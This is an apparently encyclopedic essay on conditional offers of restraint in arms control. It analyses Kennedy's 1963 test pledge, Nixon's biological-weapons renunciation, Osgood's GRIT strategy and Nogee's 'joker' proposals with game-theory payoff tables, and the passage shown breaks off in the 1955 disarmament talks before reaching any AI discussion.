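# Offers of restraint conditional on rivals' reciprocity: their record in arms control and their credibility in AI

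## What a conditional offer of restraint is, and why rivals might not believe it

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume." The Soviet Union had signed nothing at that point. However, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Kennedy also announced that test-ban talks would begin shortly in Moscow.

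Kennedy's pledge was a conditional offer of restraint, a public statement that one party will hold back from building, testing or deploying something if named rivals do, or for as long as they do. Governments have made such offers about warships, missiles and greenhouse gas emissions, and companies have made them too, most recently AI developers. People disagree about what these offers achieve. Some expect one side's concession to bring a matching one from the other. Others think the offers are really meant for voters, allies or neutral countries. A third group thinks an offer influences a rival only if it requires a sacrifice and can be checked. Much of the disagreement is about whether the rival has any reason to believe the offer.

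### Forms of the offer

The most cautious form is a promise to act if others act. Kennedy made one in an address on 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). The United States and the Soviet Union had observed a moratorium on nuclear tests (a declared, temporary halt without a treaty) from 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke it with more than 40 tests in two months. Kennedy ordered American tests in the atmosphere for late April, but said he would cancel them if the Soviet Union first signed a test ban with proper inspection, so the United States would give up nothing until then.

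In a first move, by contrast, the offerer starts holding back before any rival has agreed to do the same, usually with a deadline or a condition for continuing. Kennedy did this in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (January 1963), which suspended underground tests during talks with Moscow and warned that he would "act accordingly" if they failed. A first move puts the offerer at an immediate disadvantage, since a rival that ignores it gains time for as long as the pause lasts.

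The June 1963 speech contained a third form, the pledge not to go first. It has no deadline and ends only if the rival goes first. A party making this pledge gives up little if neither side is doing the thing at the time. Finally, a party can declare a limit with an escape clause, which releases it if a rival exceeds the limit. A navy might promise to build no more than ten submarines unless a rival builds an eleventh. Both sides then keep much of what they have, but each must be able to count what the other has built.

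A conditional offer differs from a negotiated treaty, whose parties settle the terms and take on their duties together, because its maker writes the terms alone and can withdraw them alone. Kennedy made this distinction in a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*, where he called his declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help bring one about. The definition also excludes pledges that depend on evidence or capability rather than on a rival. For example, a drug company may promise to halt a trial once a certain number of patients fall ill, regardless of what its competitors do.

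Unconditional renunciation is easiest to see in President Richard Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969, which paired it with a conditional pledge. Nixon said in the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, confine its biological research to defence and get rid of its stocks of biological weapons. He said American intelligence would keep watching other countries' biological programmes, but he named nothing they might do that would lead the United States to resume its own. He did not give up chemical weapons, and only repeated and widened a promise not to use them first. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) that the chemical programme existed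 to deter other nations and "to provide a retaliatory capability if deterrence fails". A chemical attack would therefore release the United States from its chemical pledge.

### Why both sides may race when neither wants to

States that want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this partly to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain between them. Another difficulty is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so other governments had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

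Jervis found an example of how planners reason in this position in a British army memorandum of 1903. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, considered a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and compared three cases: Britain builds, Russia builds, or both do. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so Nicholson favoured building. He left out the case in which neither country built, which a conditional offer would at least present as an option.

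Whether it can do more depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if they stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and lose the stag for everybody. In the table below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

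| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p to A, since A gets 4 if B holds back too and nothing if B races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back pays only if

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, if p ≥ 2/3.

So A should race even if it thinks B is, say, 60 per cent likely to hold back, and even though both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

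The worse it would be for A to be left behind, the surer A must be that its rival will also hold back. If restraint alone were worth 1 to A instead of 0, an even chance of the rival's restraint would be enough. If it were worth −4, A would need to be about 86 per cent sure. Jervis thought that the fear of being left behind drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and he pointed to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two camps could therefore have agreed about the odds of Soviet restraint and still have disagreed about whether to wait.

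An offer is an attempt to raise the rival's estimate of p, but words alone do this badly. A party that secretly means to race also does better if its rival holds back (it gets 3 instead of 2), so it has good reason to make the same promise as an honest party, and the rival knows this. This is why there is interest in costly signals, which are acts that a party planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Talk may still help when the two sides already come close to trusting each other and the danger is a simple misunderstanding.

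In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each side is to race while the other holds back, and the second best is mutual restraint. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever the value of p. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back; if B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. If A holds back first, B can get 3 by holding back too or 4 by racing, so B races. If A promises to hold back after B does, A will then face the same choice and race. B can foresee this, so B won't hold back first. Every form of conditional offer therefore fails between parties who meet only once and have nobody to enforce the bargain.

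Repeating the contest changes the payoffs, because a side that races in one round can lose its rival's restraint in the next. Suppose each round has a four-in-five chance of being followed by another, so the contest lasts five rounds on average. Each side can either race throughout or follow the rule in Kennedy's pledge, holding back until the other side races and racing from then on. Two sides that follow the rule get 3 each per round, or 15 in all. A side that races against a rule-follower gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 12, while the rule-follower gets 8. Two sides that race throughout get 10 each.

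| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | B follows the rule | B races throughout |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the rule | 15, 15 | 8, 12 |
| A races throughout | 12, 8 | 10, 10 |

Mutual restraint is now each side's best outcome, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. The same calculation as before gives a threshold of 2/5. Jervis likewise argued, without calculating a threshold, that one can analyse an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma much as one analyses the stag hunt.

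This works only under certain conditions. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. If a single round can settle the whole contest, the prospect of losing the rival's later restraint cannot deter a side from racing. Each side must also be able to detect the other's racing fairly soon. With these numbers, a side that can race for three rounds before its rival notices ends up with 14.9, just short of the 15 it would have earned through restraint. If it can hide for four rounds, it gets 15.9 and does better by cheating. Jervis valued inspection partly because it gives warning of such cheating. He also saw merit in breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other as it goes and loses little if the other defects.

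### Two kinds of credibility

A rival weighing a conditional offer has to judge how likely the offerer is to hold back if matched (promise credibility) and how likely it is to start again if not matched (resumption credibility). Without promise credibility, the rival expects to be left behind if it holds back. Without resumption credibility, it expects to be able to race alone for as long as it likes, which is its best outcome in a prisoner's dilemma.

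The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" will stop a man only if he also believes the unspoken half, "And if you stop I won't," because he has little reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, builds on this point.

Steps that make a government's threat to resume more believable can make its promise of restraint less believable, and vice versa. A government that keeps its test site staffed and its devices ready can clearly resume testing next month, but it also looks as if it plans to. If it dismantles the site, its promise becomes easier to believe, but its rival risks less by cheating. *When Do Threats Work?*, a study of attempts to force four countries out of nuclear weapons programmes, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.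 Libya is the most striking of the four cases. The invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003 made Western threats more believable than ever, and Muammar Qaddafi responded by demanding assurances that he would not be next. He gave up his programme after the United States and Britain had worked to provide them. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple him.

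Cebul and colleagues tested the idea on the American public. They presented a national sample with an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and whether it had shown restraint in the past when others complied with its demands. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. The respondents were ordinary citizens considering an invented crisis, and both this study and the Libyan case concern demands backed by punishment. A threat to start building again is milder than a threat to bomb, so the trade-off may be weaker for offers of restraint. If it does carry over, rivals should readily believe a race leader's threat to resume building and doubt its promise to stop.

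In 1962, some people urged Kennedy to try another moratorium while staying constantly ready to resume testing. According to the White House text, he replied that top scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely in case another nation broke its word. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had prepared its 1961 tests in secret over many months. If Kennedy was right, a halt weakens an open society's ability to resume faster than it weakens a closed one's. He was justifying new tests, so he had reason to put the difficulty strongly. Less than a year later, he paused underground testing and said that the country was "maintaining the capability and readiness to resume our test program at any time". But that pause was tied to talks then in progress, and in the same statement he ruled out another indefinite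 moratorium.

Later events suggest that the worry was sound over longer periods. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, traces the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded in return for supporting the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests. One was to keep the facilities needed to resume such tests promptly. By 1976 underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important, readiness was expensive, and President Gerald Ford cut the requirement to a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress barred any spending on it. As the halt continued, it became more believable that the United States would keep to it, but less believable that the country could quickly resume atmospheric testing.

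Promises weaken with time because, as Jervis observed, leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a rival that trusts the present government has to think about the next one. Verification (checking that the other party is holding back) partly eases the conflict between the two kinds of credibility, since a government that expects early warning of cheating can safely keep less capability ready.

### What would show that an offer worked

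Matching means restraint by the rival that it would not have shown without the offer. Restraint that merely follows an offer is weak evidence of matching, as Kennedy's 1963 pledge shows. Within two months of the pledge, the two governments had initialled a treaty against atmospheric tests. But the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had written to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", in a letter quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). The two governments had also agreed to hold talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke. According to the State Department, Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman on 26 July, the day after the initialling, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He was praising the speech as a whole, so his remark is evidence that Moscow welcomed it but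 not that the pledge prevented any Soviet tests.

Restraint that looks like a response can also have other causes. South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal after years of foreign pressure, yet *When Do Threats Work?* attributes the decision to the white government's wish not to hand the weapons to a Black-majority successor. The best evidence is what the rival's leaders said to one another at the time, which historians can occasionally obtain. Captured documents and recordings from Iraq show Saddam Hussein telling his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had stopped believing that compliance would bring sanctions relief. Statistical studies of many disputes can seldom show leaders' reasons in this way. Cebul and colleagues criticize earlier work on coercion on these grounds, because some of the factors that weaken a state's assurances in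 that work might plausibly affect its threats as well.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons shows how badly the public record can mislead about whether a rival has reciprocated. According to CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme at the end of 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than three years after Nixon's announcement, and the Soviet Union joined, so the public dates alone suggested that American restraint had brought Soviet restraint. American and Soviet negotiators had removed a British provision for on-site verification from the convention's text, and the Soviet programme violated the convention from the time it came into force in 1975.

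Nixon's decision did not cause that programme, which began in about 1928 according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. He places the Soviet decision to build a new generation of weapons between 1969 and 1971. The conditions he considers behind it include the threats Soviet leaders saw abroad and how they decided on new arms. He also gives weight to the ambitions of Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and used the military to bring genetic engineering into the country.

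Zilinskas's co-written history of the Soviet programme suggests that American intelligence operatives spread false stories that convinced communist leaders the United States was still secretly making biological weapons (as reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax as a result. So Moscow did not believe even an unconditional renunciation, partly because of the Americans' own deception. No one can say whether a conditional offer with inspection would have fared better, because the Soviet documents remain secret and the scientists who have since talked were not senior enough to know how the Politburo decided.

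## The view that a first concession brings a matching one

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, devised the best-known plan for drawing restraint from a rival. He described it to Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, in October 1961, soon after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. He said that every military move in the Cold War brought a similar move from the other side, and that each belligerent step confirmed the enemy's worst picture of the side that took it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he found this encouraging, because two governments so quick to copy each other's threats might also copy each other's peaceful acts.

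Osgood thought this had happened on a small scale earlier that year. The Soviet Union had returned the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy had repeated that American U-2 spy flights were over. Editorials in both countries had then begun to portray the other side quite differently.

### Osgood's method

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood called his plan "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. The government that goes first publicly states that it intends to reduce tension. It announces a particular act in advance, presents it as part of this policy and invites the other side to respond in some form. It then carries out the act as announced, even if the other side has not responded.

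The first acts are small. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear policy at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that they should be reversible enough to keep the country safe, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. If the adversary does something comparable, the next act can be larger. If it does nothing, the government keeps making small gestures for a considerable time, because the adversary can easily dismiss a single one as a trick. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a magazine in Portland, Oregon, quotes two further rules. Opponents should not be able to predict an act before it is announced, and the acts should vary in place and kind, covering science, culture, economics and law as well as arms.

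Meanwhile the government keeps its power to retaliate, a condition that a Macmillan psychology textbook includes in its summary of the method. Osgood wanted a "measured response" if the rival made a warlike move. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes this as firm enough to show that the new policy is not weakness, but mild enough to leave room for further progress.

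Osgood's examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and converting the American early-warning system to work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. He admitted that such acts were peripheral to disarmament. They were meant to change what each side expected of the other, so that larger cuts became possible.

Osgood wanted the first step taken before any agreement because he thought the two sides were in no condition to reach one. When each side distrusts the other's proposals, both try to extract concessions without making any. Osgood told the Tocsin meeting that words would be misunderstood until actions made them clear. Bunn adds that Osgood advised against asking for a specific response, since a mistrustful rival would probably think the demand excessive. An open invitation lets the rival choose a concession it can safely make.

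In 1965 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz went further in *Unilateral Initiatives*, counting an initiative as genuine only if no demand for a reciprocal act came before or after it. Most conditional offers fail that standard, because a rival told "we will stop if you stop" knows in advance what response is demanded and gets nothing until it complies. Osgood's argument therefore supports making the first move much more strongly than it supports promising to act if others do.

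The strategy also works best in an assurance game, where the rival is racing only out of fear. Osgood in effect assumed that mistrust accounted for much of the Cold War. Horowitz admired the strategy but doubted this assumption. He thought the conflict was about national interests and that American politics had come to depend on it. Workers in the arms industry, for instance, had jobs to lose and had been among the most hawkish groups in the country.

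Small steps limit the damage if the rival does not reciprocate, as Jervis noted of small bargains. They do not improve the odds, because halving a step halves both the risk and the gain. A rival who expects the small gestures to continue regardless can also accept them and give nothing in return. Osgood's rule that risks should grow only as the other side reciprocates limits what a rival can gain this way.

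### Experiments and tournaments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in the laboratory with several collaborators. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. For ten rounds the opponent cooperated half the time. For the next ten it followed GRIT, cooperated every time, or played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. Only GRIT drew cooperation, from competitors as well as cooperators.

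Constant cooperation failed, so generosity alone cannot explain the result. The difference is probably that a player using GRIT announces the cooperation, so the other player knows that it is deliberate and what it is for.

Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, tested conciliation from a worse starting point in two studies with 200 players. In the first, the simulated opponent began by provoking a conflict. Depending on the condition, it ignored what the player did, never cooperated, answered competition faster than cooperation, or used threats to force cooperation that it could exploit. It then switched to carefully explained conciliation, and cooperation rose significantly in every condition. In the second study, the opponent first stirred up competition with threats, insults or challenges, and conciliation worked again. But when the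 opponent went back to competing without explanation, the players became highly competitive once more.

Tit-for-tat did badly in Lindskold's experiment but very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each submitted program played 200 moves of the prisoner's dilemma against every other one. On each move, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won, to Axelrod's surprise. Many entrants to a second tournament designed their programs to counter it. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 62, according to *Direct Reciprocity*, a text on game theory.

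Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then punishes each defection once and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. A player who responds to the first defection by defecting permanently gives up any chance of restoring cooperation. Lindskold's players faced tit-for-tat for only ten rounds, after ten rounds in which their opponent had cooperated half the time, and they may not have worked out the pattern.

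Mistakes cause trouble for tit-for-tat, however. If two players are both using it and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second mistake can leave them both defecting every round.

A more generous version of the rule forgives a defection with some probability q. If q is 1/4, the reprisals after a single mistake last three rounds on average and then stop. But too much generosity invites cheating. A player who defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round it gets nothing instead of 3 unless its opponent forgives it, so its expected loss is

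3 × (1 − q).

When q is 1/4, cheating loses 2.25 points, more than the 2 it gains. Cheating becomes worthwhile once q rises above 1/3, because the loss then falls below 2. So the best rule in a world with errors is only somewhat forgiving.

Governments make errors of this kind, for example in telling small underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. These errors are a reason to follow Osgood's advice to persist through setbacks and answer provocation mildly. They are also a reason to make the first concession, because two players punishing each other under strict tit-for-tat will continue until one of them cooperates first. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed the experiments along with studies of relations between nations. He concluded that general reciprocity, combined with one-sided cooperative acts to break such deadlocks, usually wins an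 adversary's cooperation.

The players in these experiments were individuals, however, not governments. A laboratory player sees each of the opponent's choices, knows the payoffs, decides alone and can lose only points. A bad round does not weaken the player in the next one, whereas a state that falls behind in an arms race may face a stronger rival for years. Lindskold's conciliatory opponent was also a script, with no generals, allies or voters to object when a concession went unanswered. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a government would persist with GRIT for long enough.

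The experimenters also set the payoffs, whereas national leaders place their own values on the outcomes. Patchen argued in *When Does Reciprocity in the Actions of Nations Occur?* that hostile acts by another nation tend to raise the value leaders place on winning. If so, a long rivalry can leave at least one side preferring to come out ahead, even if both would once have welcomed restraint. A concession that would have worked early on may then fail.

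### Exchanges between governments

For evidence about states, Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used three sets of events data, in which researchers score the recorded actions of governments by how cooperative or hostile they are. Their statistical method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour towards another from the past behaviour of all three. A much simplified equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union would be

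A(t) = a + b × A(t−1) + c × S(t−1) + other terms.

Here A is how cooperatively the United States treats the Soviet Union in a given period, and S is how cooperatively the Soviet Union treats the United States. If b is large, the United States tends to keep doing what it did before. If c is positive, it tends to answer Soviet cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. The other terms include both countries' dealings with China.

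Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated, and that their relations improved over the decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a further analysis, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they described the behaviour of all three as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. The routine is another reason to persist with concessions, as Osgood advised, because a single friendly act may have little effect on a government that mostly continues its existing policy.

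These results show that cooperation tended to follow cooperation. They are weaker evidence of matching, because an outside event can make two governments friendlier one after the other. The cooperation was also not mainly about weapons, and a government can answer a friendly speech with another while it continues to build missiles. Only one of the six initiatives that Goldstein and Freeman studied in detail, Mikhail Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests in July 1985, was a halt in arms activity. The others included the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's conciliatory diplomacy at the Bandung conference in 1955 and Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

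Reciprocity may not lead to lasting cooperation, either, because rivals who return concessions usually return hostile acts too. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the same method to 12 pairs of countries. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether relations would improve in the long run. They concluded that responding to each other, to the United States, or to both was necessary but not sufficient for regional states to cooperate more over the long term.

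### The Kennedy experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that something close to a real trial of Osgood's ideas took place in 1963. "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), his account of it, begins with the pledge Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. According to the State Department's record, he gave it "to make clear our good faith and solemn convictions on the matter".

The Soviet government turned off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear the speech on Voice of America, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the whole text. Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between them. In late July American, Soviet and British negotiators completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere,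 in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. It came into force on 10 October. That month the United Nations General Assembly, with the support of both superpowers, called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

In the months that followed, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Bunn writes that nobody negotiated these steps in detail or verified them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

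Etzioni thought the process began to stall in the autumn of 1963, mainly because of Washington. The Soviet Union had matched American concessions, though critics had warned it would take advantage of them, and then added initiatives of its own, which Washington had to answer to preserve the new mood. The administration worried that Western hopes were running too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. In a 2013 Belfer Center article, Bunn says Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson, so the exchanges may have lasted longer than Etzioni thought. Either way, this is the best evidence for Osgood's view, since the Soviet Union did more than the sceptics had expected.

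It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book and drew on his ideas. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but he was close enough to the decision that he would probably have known about a deliberate programme of graduated steps.

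The steps were also less one-sided than they looked. Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviet government informally before the speech, and the two sides did the same before each of the later cuts. Osgood wanted initiatives that the adversary could not predict, but in 1963 each side often had a fair idea of how the other would react before it announced anything. This made a first concession much safer than it would have been under his rules.

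### Other explanations for 1963

Some of the Soviet restraint came before the speech. Bunn counts a pause in Soviet nuclear testing among the replies to Kennedy, but the Soviet Union had not tested since December 1962. The American pledge may have helped to prolong the pause, but it cannot have started it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger of war. It also ended in an exchange of concessions, in which Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev's letter about ending nuclear tests followed within two months. But the crisis did not produce a treaty by itself, and the following spring the two governments were still arguing about how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need.

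Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also reaching a crisis. In July 1963, talks between a Chinese delegation and the Soviet Communist Party broke down in Moscow while the test-ban negotiators were meeting in the same city. China denounced the treaty. With the alliance failing, Khrushchev had less reason to defer to Chinese objections and more reason to want calm in the West. Goldstein and Freeman found that relations between any two of the three powers were connected to relations with the third, which makes this explanation more plausible.

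In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty much like the one of 1963, exempting underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Khrushchev publicly accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy's speech. The missile crisis, the worsening quarrel with China and the speech all came in the ten months between, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of them did most to change his position. The speech may also have helped the Moscow talks succeed, though they had been arranged before Kennedy gave it.

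Observers also disagree about how much restraint the treaty contained. The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations a theatre of delusion and cited the treaty as the outstanding example. Both sides kept the right to test underground and continued to do so.

The quickest Soviet responses are the hardest to attribute to Cuba or China, because the government stopped its jamming to let people hear this particular speech and its newspapers printed the text. Moscow gave up little with these responses, and it could have reversed the halt in bomber production later. A first concession probably did bring matching ones in June 1963, but they were about as modest as the pledge that prompted them.

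## The view that offers are aimed at other audiences

A government can gain from an offer of restraint even if its rival refuses, and sometimes because its rival refuses. Allies who were uneasy about an arms build-up may start to blame the rival for it. Neutral governments may side with the offerer at the United Nations, and voters may accept a larger military budget once the rival has turned down the alternative. On this view, the offer is meant for these audiences, so it hardly matters whether the rival matches it.

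American officials sometimes talked this way in private. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that the United States could work out any disarmament plan with a powerful nation it did not trust. He still thought the government had to keep trying, because otherwise the world would conclude that it wanted to keep its nuclear superiority, or even to start a war, and the United States might lose its allies. At the same meeting, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan and said that a Soviet refusal would place on Moscow "the onus for failing to make progress". Richard C. Davis, in a Cold War paper that the Nautilus Institute (2012) put online, wrote that both superpowers publicly made proposals that each knew the other would find unacceptable,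 then accused each other of intransigence.

Some offers would benefit the side that makes them even if the rival accepted, because they freeze an advantage. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* says that Russia usually lagged in military technology and often called for bans on weapons it did not yet have, while the United States was often ahead and called for freezes. According to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, the United States made the same calculation in the 1950s and 1960s, when it proposed that both sides stop making nuclear material for weapons. How strongly it supported the idea depended on how its military saw the balance between the two stockpiles.

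### The joker

The best-known account of offers designed to be rejected comes from the political scientist Joseph Nogee. His *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960) reviewed almost fifteen years of East-West talks, and he returned to the subject with John Spanier in *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962). Nogee wrote that every plan from either side combined proposals with wide popular appeal and at least one feature, which he called the joker, that the other side could not possibly accept. The joker forced the rival to reject the whole plan, and the proposer could then say that the rival opposed disarmament.

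The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over the punishment of violators. The United States insisted on this even though everyone knew how attached the Soviet Union was to the veto. Nogee pointed out that the demand was missing from the earlier draft on which the plan was based. The plan did not need it, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator under the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Soviet Union responded by proposing an immediate ban on atomic weapons without a workable system of control, which Moscow knew Washington would never accept.

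The joker, or unacceptable condition, in a proposal could also change over time. From 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the major powers cut their forces by a third. It had far more men under arms than the West, so a proportional cut would have left the Western powers permanently inferior. In 1955 it gave up this demand and accepted Western figures, but required states to close their military bases in other countries, which in Nogee's reading meant dissolving NATO. By 1957 negotiators were usually putting the joker in the second or third stage of a plan, where a casual reader was less likely to notice it. Nogee thought these substitutions explained why the two sides had seemed to draw closer for years without agreeing.

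He allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points and others left over from unresolved arguments inside a government. The American record also contains hints of deliberate design. At the January 1955 meeting, a State Department official asked whether the group supported a Defense Department paper's idea of a plan that would be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, rejected this approach and said he wanted a plan both sides could accept. The general responsible for the paper said the armed services saw no benefit in disarmament unless Soviet intentions changed, but did not want an insincere plan. An American chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents records a 1954 suggestion, made on behalf of the British foreign secretary Anthony Eden, that the West could propose a halt to nuclear tests "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda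 advantage". Dulles approved advice not to propose it.

A joker is most useful to a government that would rather race than see both sides hold back. Game theorists call a contest between two such governments Deadlock.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, repeating this game does not help, because neither side values the mutual restraint it would lose by racing. One government with these preferences is enough to prevent a bargain, since it will race whatever the other does.

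Suppose that A makes an offer anyway. If B refuses, both race, and A gets 3 plus some goodwill, g, from allies and voters. If B accepts and A keeps its word, A gets 2. With a chance q that B accepts, the offer is worth making if

(1 − q)(3 + g) + 2q > 3, that is, if q < g/(1 + g).

If the goodwill is worth a quarter of a point, A gains on average from any offer that B is less than 20 per cent likely to accept. Adding a joker brings q, the chance that B accepts, close to zero, so A loses almost nothing on average by making the offer. If B does accept, A can still back out and go on racing, with some embarrassment.

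### The Western plan of 1955

The United States faced roughly this problem in May 1955. Five powers had been negotiating privately in a United Nations subcommittee for a year. The Western members wanted ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Britain and France had also proposed banning nuclear weapons once three-quarters of the conventional force cuts were complete. On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted the ceilings and the timing of the ban. It also proposed control posts at strategic points and an early end to nuclear tests. According to Hansard (1955), the British minister Anthony Nutting told Parliament that the plan "adopts several of the key proposals" that he and his Western colleagues had been urging on the Soviet delegate for weeks.

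The United States was moving the other way. In March President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen to review disarmament policy, and Stassen reported on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet move. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that one of his main points was that the United States should stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons. Eisenhower largely agreed that such a ban offered little safety. In July, according to Hansard, the British MP William Warbey asked Nutting to deny press suggestions that the government had revised its policy "now that there is a distinct prospect of agreement".

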